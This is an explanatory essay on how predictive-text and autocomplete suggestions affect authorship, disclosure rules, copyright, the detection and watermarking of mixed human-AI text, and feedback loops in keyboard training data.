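People's own behaviour doesn't follow any of these positions consistently. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each made four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one themselves. For the others, they changed up to 30 words of a GPT-3-generated text, picked one of three generated texts, or received one text they couldn't alter.

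Participants generally felt that the generated postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each type of generated postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned AI in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Editing made people feel more in control than choosing or simply receiving a text but did not significantly increase their sense of ownership.

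Some participants even said the AI partly owned the postcard they had written themselves. Draxler and colleagues suggest that these participants may have reused phrases from the generated postcards, or answered carelessly. If they did reuse phrases, they were unusually good at noticing that exposure to the generated text had influenced their writing.

In a second experiment, 96 people selected the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them named the AI. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the large increase suggests that people in the first often left out the AI because nothing reminded them to include it. An email program has no menu or box for naming the author.

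The same 96 people also posted a card that they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written, and 79 of them credited the ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report a highly significant difference, with a test statistic of 31.92, but that figure doesn't fit their counts. They used McNemar's test for paired answers, in which a gap of eight people can produce a value of at most 8. Depending on how individuals answered, the difference might not be significant.

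Participants' reasons for not crediting the AI resemble the first philosophical position. Several called it a tool, and one pointed out that nobody mentions using Word or Google Docs. Others thought the lack of effort would offend the recipient. The study used whole postcards about an imaginary trip, so its percentages don't apply to completions. Still, people who don't credit an AI for a whole postcard are unlikely to credit one for a closing phrase.

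*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) reports a survey of 155 employees of a large technology company about how much credit different kinds of help deserve. Participants imagined writing something at work with either an AI or a human colleague. Scores ran from -3 (the participant was the sole author) to 3 (the helper was the sole author).

| The helper's contribution | AI | Human colleague |
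|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | -2.74 | -2.15 |
| Writes a few sentences | -1.74 | -1.38 |
| Adds new ideas | -1.03 | -0.79 |
| Writes the whole text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

On average, participants thought that an AI that wrote a few sentences should be acknowledged, while one that added new ideas should be a secondary author. By that standard, the source of the opinion piece's argument deserves more credit than the source of its 28 words. The last row shows that the amount of text also mattered, but it wasn't the only thing participants considered. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier research on creative work with AI.

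The AI received less credit than a human colleague for most of the same contributions, though the difference for new ideas wasn't significant. The participants were judging imaginary cases in which they knew exactly what the helper had done, but a writer using completions may not know what the AI contributed. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people overestimated by 12 percent how accurately they could identify the source of an idea. Some people could therefore deny an AI credit it deserved under their own rules, or credit it with an idea that was theirs.

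Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 people about a novelist who had received low, medium or high levels of help from a person or an AI in writing a short novel. The amount of help affected how far people regarded the novelist as the author, but whether the helper was a person or an AI did not. However, people credited an AI helper with less authorship than a human helper who had done the same work.

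A novelist loses as much credit for authorship when an AI helps as when a person does, but the AI gains less than the person would, so some of the credit seems to disappear. This fits poorly with the idea that AI is merely a tool, since a novelist loses no credit by using a word processor. It also doesn't fit a simple version of shared authorship, in which the helper gains whatever credit the writer loses.

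People also thought it more important to disclose a human's help than an AI's. Consistent with this, research reviewed in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) found that writers are far less likely to disclose or credit AI than human collaborators. That paper distinguishes disclosure, which can be a simple yes or no, from attribution, which explains what the AI contributed. The distinction matters for completions because the honest yes-or-no answer is "yes" for the text message, the email and the opinion piece, so a reader couldn't tell which of them got its argument from the software.

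## Where do laws, publishers and academic bodies draw the line?

Most rules on AI-written text date from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and were drafted mainly with chatbots in mind. Few mention predictive text, so writers usually have to work out from wording meant for chatbots whether they need to label a word, closing phrase or argument that the software suggested.

The answers also differ because the rules have different purposes. The European Union wants people to be able to recognise AI text, for example, whereas US copyright law determines who, if anyone, owns it.

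### The EU's duty to mark AI text

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), products already on the market had until December 2, so the extra time for established products such as Gmail and Word has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The duty applies to the company that provides the tool, so a writer who accepts a completion doesn't have to mark anything.

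The Act exempts AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, which "does not involve generating new content". Autocorrect qualifies when it changes "teh" to "the", but autocomplete does not when it extends "Let" to "Let me know if you have any questions", because it adds seven new words.

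A company might rely instead on the Act's exception for AI that doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. A completion doesn't change the typed words, so this argument is reasonable for a closing phrase. It is much weaker for the opinion piece about social media, in which the assistant supplied the main argument. The Commission counts changes to a text's meaning, style or intent as substantial, and a new argument changes what an essay means. The Commission also treats a mixture of human and AI writing as synthetic content, so it wouldn't help that the writer typed 84 of the 112 words.

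The Commission says the marking duty also doesn't cover "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", and its examples include single words and image captions. This clearly exempts an ordinary suggestion bar. It probably exempts the closing phrase too, since many captions are at least eight words long, but the Commission sets no length limit. Two suggested sentences about loneliness would be hard to describe as a short sequence.

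This exclusion seems to apply to each output separately. In the message "See you tomorrow at the station", the keyboard supplied five of the six words but offered them one at a time, so each was exempt. If it had offered all five at once, the exemption would be less certain, even though the message would be the same.

The Commission mentions autocomplete by name in connection with another Article 50 duty, which requires companies to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. It lists "text and code auto-completion techniques" among the systems that don't interact with people in this way. That doesn't settle whether the completed text needs a mark, because the marking duty has its own conditions.

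The person who receives the text isn't interacting with an AI system either. The Commission gives the example of a customer service employee who communicates with the help of AI tools. By the same reasoning, nobody has to warn the recipient of a smart reply, as long as a person chose to send it.

The Commission also exempts assistive technology for people with disabilities if it only transforms what the person put in. A device that expands a few letters into the word its user intended fits this exemption well, but one that proposes a whole sentence the user hadn't thought of fits less well, even though it could save much more effort.

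These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. A court could decide that a closing phrase needs a mark, or that a longer completion does not.

### What a mark could achieve

The EU also has a voluntary code that explains how companies can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and it adds no duties to those the Act already imposes, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final version appeared on June 10, 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, the Commission reports on a separate page.

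Signatories generally have to combine several kinds of mark, including digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Metadata is information about a file's origin that travels with the file. A text watermark usually steers the model's word choices into a pattern that software can detect.

Both methods suit a whole document better than a few words within a sentence. Metadata could show that an email contains AI text, but not which words. A watermark needs a series of choices between words, and a stock phrase offers very few. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the code, asks for advice on very short texts because marking them would reduce their quality.

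According to the law firm PLMJ, the final code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and gives only specialists access to it. So even if a company marked its longer completions, a client who received one in an email probably couldn't check for the mark.

### Labels that readers can see

Article 50 also requires professional users of AI to put a visible label on some published text. The requirement covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that aims to inform the public about a matter of public interest. Private correspondence is not published text, even when it is professional, so the email to the client needs no label. Anything a person writes for purely personal reasons is also exempt.

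An opinion piece about the effects of social media would be covered if a newspaper published it. But the newspaper doesn't have to label it if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has had control over it, and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects a reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts, not just the spelling. Most newspapers could meet this standard with their normal editing.

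The exception ends if somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. If an editor adds a sentence at that stage and lets the software finish it, the article could therefore need a label, though correcting a typo with AI would not have that effect.

Human review is a sensible protection against false statements but a weaker one against slanted suggestions. An accurate essay can still leave out one side, and a fact-checker would have no reason to change it.

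### Copyright in the United States

US copyright law limits what a writer can own but doesn't require labels on text. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that using AI to "assist rather than stand in for human creativity" doesn't affect copyright protection. A person can own the parts they wrote and the creative way they selected and arranged the rest, but not material that AI generated without enough human control.

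Since March 2023, the Copyright Office has required people who register a work to declare AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is more than de minimis, meaning too trivial to matter. Keyboard suggestions should rarely be a problem, because copyright doesn't protect single words or short phrases, such as "Let me know if you have any questions", even when a person thinks of them.

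The 28 accepted words in the opinion piece are a closer case. If they form two original sentences, the writer might have to exclude them from the copyright claim. The writer would still own the story about the lonely cousin, and could have owned the whole essay by declining the suggestion and making the same argument in their own words. The Copyright Office says that consulting an AI's output without incorporating it should not affect a work's protection. Copyright covers the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves, so it wouldn't matter that the argument came from the software.

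Copyright law therefore takes no account of the exposure effect. A writer could own the copyright in a whole essay even if every argument in it came from suggestions they declined, while someone who planned the essay alone might have to exclude a few sentences from their claim because the software finished them.

In the main court decision since the report, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the judges left open how much a human author may take from AI.

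### Academic papers

Researchers who build language models were among the first to make an explicit rule for predictive text. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2023) told people submitting papers to its annual conference to describe any use of AI writing assistants, but exempted "predictive keyboards or tools like smart compose in google docs", spelling checkers and other tools that help only with language.

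The same policy did, however, ask authors to acknowledge Copilot, a tool that offers inline completions for computer code. ACL had particular reasons for this, including a lawsuit over Copilot and the risk that it would reproduce code under an incompatible licence. Still, ACL exempted completions in prose but not in code, so being an autocomplete tool was evidently not enough for an exemption.

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which ACL last approved in September 2025, still exempts predictive keyboards and "tools that offer suggestions during typing" from disclosure. But authors must disclose AI that creates content or gives them new research ideas that they then develop themselves.

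These rules conflict when a researcher accepts a suggested explanation for an odd result while writing a paragraph. The suggestion appeared during typing, which suggests that the exemption applies. But ACL titles that exemption "Short-form input assistance", and the explanation may be a new idea. The safest reading is that the researcher must disclose the idea, whatever tool supplied it. That reading would also cover someone who declined the suggestion but used the explanation.

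ACL's reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, asks authors whether they used AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, in their research, coding or writing. Its checklist refers authors to the ethics policy. EACL, the society's European conference, does the same for its 2027 meeting and has added a check for references that don't exist, which are much easier to prove than undisclosed use of autocomplete.

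Journals tend to distinguish editing from generating. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempts AI copy-editing that improves the readability, style or grammar of text a person has written, but not autonomous content creation. Autocomplete suggests words before there is a sentence to edit, so it doesn't easily fit this exemption. In November 2023, *Science* adopted a broader rule that asked authors to report AI tools they had used to help write a manuscript. Read literally, the rule includes Smart Compose, although probably not many authors have reported it.

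Some researchers think authors should decide for themselves whether to report AI help with writing. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini et al. (2025) find three arguments for compulsory disclosure insufficient: that it stops people taking credit for a machine's work, helps readers evaluate a paper and helps editors enforce their policies. But they define writing assistance as revising existing text, so their conclusion doesn't extend to a tool that proposes the next sentence.

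An international group is trying to replace these varying rules with one standard for research articles. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether another expert in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI use. Spelling correction and polishing would generally be exempt.

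Unlike the other rules, the proposal asks authors to consider the cumulative effect of repeated AI use, even if each use seems minor. A researcher who accepted 200 short completions would have to consider them together, whereas the EU's exclusion for short outputs seems to allow dismissing them one by one. Weaver and colleagues decided against a numerical limit because there is no single clear way to calculate how much of a work AI influenced.

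This is still a proposal. In the second of three rounds of consultation, which ran from July to October 2026, the group asked respondents whether they agreed that repeated minor uses could add up to something worth disclosing.

### Books and Wikipedia

In September 2023, Amazon began requiring authors who publish through its Kindle service to tell it when a book is AI-generated. A book counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created the text, even if the author then edited it heavily. If the author wrote the text and used AI to improve it or to suggest ideas, the book counts as AI-assisted and the author need not report it.

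Amazon's definition of AI-generated seems to apply to a suggested paragraph that a novelist accepts, because AI created the text. If the novelist takes the plot from an AI but writes every sentence, the book is only AI-assisted. As in copyright law, the distinction depends on where the words came from, even if the plot has much more effect on the book. Amazon gave no minimum amount of text, so a literal reading would include a single accepted word, though Amazon can hardly have intended that.

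The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" certification in January 2025. It lets authors put a mark on books written by people, with exceptions for minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks. These exceptions should cover an occasional word from a phone keyboard, but probably not a suggested sentence on every page. However, the Guild relies mainly on authors' own declarations.

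English Wikipedia has a stricter rule. In March 2026, its volunteer editors banned using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for translation and basic copy-editing of a person's own writing. An inline completion from such a model would break the rule if it added content, but a suggestion from a small keyboard model presumably would not, because that isn't a large language model. Volunteers often can't tell which kind of model they are using.

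The table applies each rule to three lengths of suggestion. Several answers are interpretations, because the rules don't address the case directly.

| Rule | One word from a keyboard | A stock phrase of seven words | A new argument of two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to mark output | No mark | Probably no mark | Probably needs a mark |
| EU label for readers | No label | No label in private email | Label if published on a public matter without proper review |
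| US copyright registration | Nothing to exclude | Nothing to exclude | Exclude the words if more than trivial |
| ACL papers | Exempt | Exempt | Disclose if it gives the author a new research idea |
| Proposed research standard | Exempt unless many uses add up | Exempt unless many uses add up | Disclose if it shapes the author's judgement |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Probably AI-generated |
| "Human Authored" mark | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed only as a minor use |
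| English Wikipedia | Probably allowed | Depends on the model | Prohibited if from a large language model |

### Do the reasons for exempting short suggestions still hold?

ACL wrote in 2023 that predictive keyboards and Smart Compose had drawn no objections because hardly anyone would use them "to generate a long, unique and coherent text", which it thought would be impractical.

That was a fair description of most typing tools in 2023, though some students in the 2016 phrase experiment had already let suggestions write nearly all of a short restaurant review. Completion tools based on large language models can now supply relevant sentences for as long as the writer accepts them. Cahill and colleagues kept ACL's exemption but left out the original explanation, so the current policy gives no reason for the exemption.

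ACL also compared typing suggestions to tools that help only with language. The comparison holds when the writer has already decided what to say, as with "tomorrow", but not when a suggestion supplies a topic or an argument. The same tool can do both within a minute, so a rule that exempts a type of tool will exempt some suggestions that change the content of a text. ACL's separate rule on new ideas corrects for this in research papers, but most of the other rules have no equivalent.

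The technical reason for exempting short text from marking remains strong, because one word cannot hold a reliable watermark, however much language models improve. But this reason is unrelated to how much a suggestion influences the writer. A single suggested word can still replace a more specific one, as "man" replaced "baseball player" in the caption experiment.

There is also a good practical argument against disclosing every suggestion, because almost every text would need the same notice and readers would learn nothing from it. Disclosure is more useful if limited to cases that matter to the reader. This supports exempting routine help of any length, including a full sentence of courtesies, but not a full sentence that contains the main point.

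A limit based on length would be easy to apply but would often give the wrong answer. A suggested 20-word apology for a late reply may change nothing important, while the two suggested words "mental health" could determine an essay's subject. The threshold Weaver and colleagues propose is better in this respect because it is based on influence on the writer's judgement.

Its weakness is that writers have to recognise that influence themselves. The group is considering whether every article should include a statement on AI, even if it only declares that the authors did not use AI in a way that meets the threshold. Many of the people who felt uninfluenced in the opinion experiments could have honestly signed such a declaration even though it was false.

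## Can text written with suggestions be identified or kept out of training data?

Accepted completions can rarely be identified from the text alone. This is a problem for teachers and editors, because most disclosure rules rely on writers to report what the software contributed, and writers often don't know. It is also a problem for companies that collect human writing to train language models and would like to check millions of texts at once.

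### Why finished text carries so little trace

Software that detects AI writing relies on statistical patterns, such as a long run of words to which a language model assigns high probability, because it can't determine where each word came from. A pattern needs some length before it can be distinguished from chance, and a suggestion bar supplies one word at a time. Even when a writer types "Let" and accepts the rest of "Let me know if you have any questions", autocomplete adds only seven words to a 60-word email.

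Text written with suggestions is often the same as what the writer would have typed anyway, so no detector could tell the two apart. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Smart Compose, about two thirds of the suggestions matched what people had actually written in their emails.

Stock phrases also make it unclear what a detector should look for. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, distinguish whether a person produced a passage from whether it resembles human writing. A closing phrase supplied by software still resembles human writing, because many people have typed the same words by hand, and a detector that flagged it would also flag their writing.

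### How detectors do on mixed text

CoAuthor, a public set of writing logs, is some of the most useful material for testing detectors of machine-suggested text. It contains 1,445 texts by 63 writers who could ask GPT-3 for sentences, then accept, edit or reject them. The logs record where each sentence came from, so researchers can check whether a detector labels it correctly.

In *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained ten classifiers to label each CoAuthor sentence as human, AI or a mixture. They scored the results with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best classifier scored 0.40. When the researchers gave the classifiers the exact points where authorship changed, the best score was still only 0.52.

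Short passages caused much of the difficulty. With the boundaries given, the best score was 0.67 for texts in which each author's runs averaged more than six sentences, but 0.45 where they averaged three or fewer. Zeng and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to people picking the suggestions that suit them, so that the suggested sentences they keep resemble human writing more than typical machine output does.

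Most completions are much shorter than a whole sentence, so a tapped word or a closing phrase should be even harder to detect. But GPT-3 is old and these classifiers were fairly simple, so newer detectors might do better.

Dycke and colleagues tested how well eight openly available detectors could pick out CoAuthor texts in which AI had supplied at least half of the words. The best detector would rank a mostly AI text above a mostly human one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On average, AI had supplied 24 percent of a CoAuthor text, and the authorship had switched between human and AI about 20 times. The AI share is close to that in the opinion piece about social media, where 28 of the 112 words were accepted completions.

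The researchers also collected 362 new texts using an editor that logged everything, and tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on them. In the table, F1 combines the share of target passages a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The false-alarm rate is the share of other passages that it flags.

| What the detector had to find | GPTZero F1 | Pangram F1 | GPTZero false alarms | Pangram false alarms |
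|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts at least half AI | 0.91 | 0.93 | 12% | 16% |
| Sentences at least half AI | 0.87 | 0.85 | 18% | 34% |
| AI sentences that answer the question or contain a key idea | 0.45 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% |

The commercial detectors did well on whole texts. But AI had supplied about half of the words in this collection, usually after the writer asked it to continue or revise a passage. That made the task much easier than finding a few completions in an email. The open detectors did far worse, and the typical one flagged 99 percent of the texts that were less than half AI-written.

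The low scores for key ideas show that the detectors couldn't separate AI sentences that supply an argument from those that don't, which is the distinction a reader of the opinion piece would care about most. The scores don't mean that the detectors missed the sentences with key ideas, because flagging an AI sentence that only rephrased something counted as a false alarm here. Neither product is advertised as able to judge ideas.

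### Lightly edited text

More recent detectors try to estimate how much AI has changed a human text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) trained one on texts that chatbots had revised following instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". The detector sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for GPTZero.

That result is good, but it applies to a different kind of help. A chatbot asked to make a text more descriptive can change every sentence, while a completion doesn't change the words already typed. The researchers also decided in advance to treat very small changes as human, reasoning that nobody could detect an added comma or a corrected typo. Of the nine Grammarly editing commands they tried, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores.

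*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) went further and scored individual words. Its system ranked a word that AI had edited above an unedited one 88.5 percent of the time. It gave inserted words higher scores on average than replaced ones, so it might detect a long completion more easily than a corrected spelling. But it was trained on texts that AI had been instructed to edit, and light correction barely changed its scores.

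Research on AI-edited text suggests that a text with a few completions may differ from human writing in other ways than a fully generated text does, so even a sensitive detector of generated text might miss it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 edited ones. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts, by about two standard deviations, and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses different words. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. Style measures could distinguish edited texts from generated ones much better than from human ones.

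Completions might leave another pattern. In the caption experiment, people used fewer unpredictable words when suggestions were on. But that was an average over hundreds of captions, and many people write predictable captions without help.

### Why watermarks need longer passages

A watermark makes a model's text identifiable without guesses about style. A language model normally picks each word by a random draw weighted by probability. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the draw. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance. According to *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Google watermarks text from Gemini this way, and Anthropic has begun to do so in new Claude models.

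The detector gives each word a score s for how well it agrees with the key. It then combines the scores of all T words:

z = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T - μT) / (σ√T)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in unmarked text. Suppose watermarked words score m standard deviations above average, and only k of the T words carry the mark. The expected result is then

z = km / √T

This example uses an invented m of 0.4 and counts each word as one unit. If a model had written all 112 words of the opinion piece, z would be about 4.2, above the 3.1 that unmarked text exceeds about once in a thousand times. With 84 words typed and the other 28 accepted from suggestions, z is only about 1.1. It would still be only 2.1 if the detector could examine those 28 words alone. For the 60-word email, in which the software supplied seven words of the closing phrase, z is below 0.4.

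Stock phrases make this worse because m depends on how much choice the model has. After "Let me know if you have any", almost any draw will produce "questions", so the word provides almost no evidence of the key. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by marking pairs of words together. In one test, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 100,000, this raised the detection rate of Google's SynthID-Text from 50.3 to 73.2 percent. The paper's theory predicts that z rises by a factor of about √2 when the words are highly predictable. In the example above, that would raise the opinion piece's z from 1.1 to 1.5, which is still far too low.

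*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) tested passages of 4 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a completion, and also found that short text is inherently harder to watermark. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing removes most of the watermark signal from text of any length, so a writer who rewords a completion has probably erased its watermark.

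A watermark of this kind relies on random draws, which some completion tools don't make. The 2019 version of Smart Compose, for example, searched for the most probable phrase. To add this watermark, Google would have had to let the system sometimes offer a less likely phrase.

Finding the marked words is harder than establishing that a text contains some. Blanchet and colleagues worked out when each is possible as texts become very long. In a text of n words, they let the share that still carries the mark be about n^(-p), and the probability the model leaves to all words except its favourite be about n^(-q). Either task requires at least

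p + q < 1

Suppose 100 words in a 10,000-word text carry the mark, so that p is 0.5. If the model gave about 6 percent of the probability to words other than the most likely one, q is 0.3 and the condition for detection holds. If it gave them only 0.4 percent, as it might in a stock phrase, q is 0.6 and the mark is undetectable. Reliably finding individual marked words requires a further condition, and sorting every word correctly into marked and unmarked is impossible for any p and q, at least for methods that judge each word by its own score. The theory concerns the limit of very long texts, so it doesn't give a cut-off for a particular email, but it suggests that scattered completions would be very hard to identify.

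### What a writing log can show

A writing log avoids these problems by recording the text as the person writes it. The editor that Dycke and colleagues built stored every insertion and deletion, every request to the AI and every response. This let them label each word as human, AI or mixed (as in a human sentence that AI had corrected). A log like this would show that the suggestion bar supplied five of the six words in "See you tomorrow at the station", which no one could tell from the message alone.

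Whether software can identify suggested text depends on where it records the writing. A keyboard app can record whether its user tapped a suggested word or typed it. A website or word processor may receive only a group of characters at once, with no direct record of whether they came from a suggestion, an autocorrection or the clipboard. Li and Myers' tracking program had this problem on Android phones. Grammarly's Authorship feature reports how much of a document the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. Such tools can easily recognise their own suggestions, but suggestions from another company's keyboard are harder to identify.

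A log also shows who entered the words, which isn't always who thought of them. If a writer reads "funny and heartwarming" in a suggestion, declines it and types the same words, the log records them as typed. It would also record a retyped chatbot essay as typed, although the lack of pauses and corrections might look odd. A log can't prove that a writer got an idea from a suggestion they rejected, either.

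Logging what people type intrudes considerably on their privacy. A log of an email to a client might record an insult the sender deleted, a salary they typed into the wrong window or ten minutes of hesitation over an apology, none of which would appear in the finished email. To protect privacy, Abouelenin and colleagues limited each typing session they used to test SwiftKey to four entries. Four entries are enough to measure how often people correct the keyboard, but tracing where an argument came from would take a much longer and more intrusive log.

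People's privacy is easier to protect when nobody needs to examine an individual text. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe for Gboard, phones encrypt data before uploading it, and only programs approved in advance can process it, inside protected hardware. Users can opt out. Google could presumably use such a system to count how many words people tap from suggestions and how many they type, without any employee reading a message. Those counts would help supply the missing statistics on how often people accept suggestions. A student accused of using AI would still have to show somebody the log of one particular essay.

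### Collecting text that only people wrote

Developers who want human writing often select text by date instead of using a detector. Text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is unlikely to include many documents written entirely by a chatbot. Thai and colleagues used human examples for EditLens that predate what they call the release of large language models in 2022.

A 2022 cut-off still lets in text from eight years of suggestions on iPhones and four years of Smart Compose. The human examples for EditLens include Google reviews, many of which people presumably typed on phones. They also include emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which are much safer because they predate Smart Compose. If some of a detector's "human" examples contain accepted completions, the detector learns to classify such text as human. That is correct for most purposes,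 but it is another reason not to expect the detector to find completions.

An earlier cutoff date would exclude more text written with suggestions, but the language would be outdated. Privacy rules once restricted SwiftKey's developers to typing from 2018 or before, and Abouelenin and colleagues say the resulting models handled recent data poorly.

Whether the completions matter depends on what the text is collected for. Developers worry about machine text in training data partly because of model collapse, a decline in quality when models learn from the output of earlier models. In the best-known experiments, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, each model learned from text generated by the previous one, and rare material disappeared first. The damage was much smaller when a tenth of the original human data stayed in the mixture. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a largely theoretical paper,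 however, Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Neither result applies directly to accepted completions. The synthetic data in that research came from models alone, whereas a person chose each completion, rejected others and wrote the text around it. Much of the accepted text is what the person would have typed anyway. If completions supplied 20 percent of the words in a collection of phone posts, and a third of those words differed from what the writers would have chosen, about 7 percent of all the words would have changed. A 500-word chatbot essay would add as much machine-chosen wording as about 75 such posts of 100 words each.

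Developers training a general language model have good reason to focus on removing fully generated documents, which detectors find fairly well, and to keep text that contains accepted suggestions. Excluding everything people might have written with suggestions would remove most recent writing from phones, including informal language that is hard to find elsewhere.

Predictive text is a bigger concern for linguists who want to know how people write unaided. Completions all push towards common wording, so their effects don't cancel out in a large collection of texts. For example, an apparent decline in rare adjectives after 2014 could come partly from predictive keyboards.

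Researchers who need unaided text can collect it themselves, though even this is difficult. Dycke and colleagues had each participant write one text with the AI turned off, and discarded texts into which anyone had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. These precautions should exclude most chatbot text. But a participant's own computer or phone may offer completions in any text box, and a completion such as "Let me know if you have any questions" is 37 characters long, well under that limit. To be certain that the text was unaided, researchers would have to turn off suggestions on the device as well as in the experiment.

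### Do keyboards learn from their own suggestions?

Companies that make typing tools train their models on what their own users write, which can include suggestions those users accepted. Google trained Smart Compose on about eight billion English emails. The preparation steps Chen and colleagues list include removing quoted messages, greetings and sign-offs, but not accepted suggestions. SwiftKey's transformer was trained on up to 628 million sentences by 6.8 million users. Abouelenin and colleagues describe filters for profanity, non-words and text in the wrong language, but mention none for accepted predictions.

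This creates a possible loop in which a keyboard suggests a word, some people accept it, and the next model learns that the word is more common. Suppose 55 percent of writers prefer "soon" in a certain place, the keyboard suggests it to everyone, and 10 percent of the others accept it. If p is the share who prefer the word and a is the acceptance rate among the rest, the word's share of the finished text is

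share = p + a(1 - p) = 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.595

The company then trains a new model on this text, and the model's estimate for "soon" rises from 55 to 59.5 percent. Because the keyboard was already suggesting "soon" to everyone, the word's share stays at 59.5 percent however often the company retrains, as long as people's preferences and willingness to accept suggestions don't change.

Changing habits could push the share higher. Suppose that in each round, a fifth of the people who accept "soon" come to prefer it. The group that prefers something else then shrinks by 2 percent per round, and after 35 rounds "soon" has about 80 percent of the text. Retraining doesn't cause this increase, because the same thing would happen with a keyboard whose model never changed, as long as it kept suggesting the word.

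Retraining matters more if the system shows only confident suggestions. If the old model was confident enough to show "soon" to only half of the writers, the word's share would be 57.25 percent. If the new model is more confident and shows it to everyone, the share rises to 59.5 percent, but it can rise no further unless people also become more willing to accept the suggestion. Smart Compose partly limited this effect because Google's engineers set the confidence threshold to produce a chosen frequency of suggestions. If they reset the threshold after each retraining, a more confident model would not make more suggestions overall, though it could suggest different phrases.

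Retraining can preserve a mistake even if the mistake doesn't grow. Suppose 48 percent of writers prefer "soon" and 52 percent prefer "tomorrow", but an early model ranks "soon" first. If 10 percent of the "tomorrow" group accept "soon", the word appears in 53.2 percent of the finished text. The next model learns that "soon" is more common and keeps suggesting it. Testing that model against recent emails would appear to confirm the ranking. Training only on typed words would have corrected it.

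The feedback loop could be stronger for one person than for the whole population. Smart Compose's personal model learned from the user's sent mail, which would include any completions they had accepted, and it did not account for the recipient. Suppose someone often accepts "soon" in emails to friends, which raises its probability in their personal model from 0.2 to 0.7. In an email to a client, the global model gives the word a probability of 0.5. With a weight of 0.4 on the personal model, the blended probability rises from 0.38 to 0.58. If the threshold for showing a suggestion is 0.5, the system now suggests "soon" in emails to clients as well, partly because of its own earlier suggestions.

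Differential privacy doesn't prevent any of this, because a phrase that millions of people accept has plenty of support without any one of them.

The published descriptions are consistent with such a loop, but no company or outside researcher appears to have shown that accepted text strengthens the later suggestions of a deployed keyboard or email program. Outsiders may be able to find out more about Gboard, because Google now publishes the programs that process its uploaded data. Finding no filter in that public code would not prove that none exists, though, because a phone could remove tapped words before uploading, and the system allows some private processing of each user's data.

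Keyboard companies could test directly whether suggestions feed back into later models, since their software can distinguish tapped suggestions from typed words as people enter them. They could train one model on all the text and another of the same size on typed words only, then compare how often each suggests the phrases that the previous model favoured. Typed words are an imperfect baseline because people also pick up wording from suggestions they decline. Text from users who had suggestions turned off would be a better one.

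## What would reduce the influence?

Suggested words are hard to identify in a finished text, so the best time to limit their influence is while the person is writing. Designers could change when suggestions appear, how long they are, how many the writer sees or what the model favours. Writers can also change their own habits.

Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but mostly by measuring how much suggested text people accept or how strongly they feel the result is their own. Neither measure shows whether a remedy changed what people wrote or thought.

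### Waiting until the writer knows what to say

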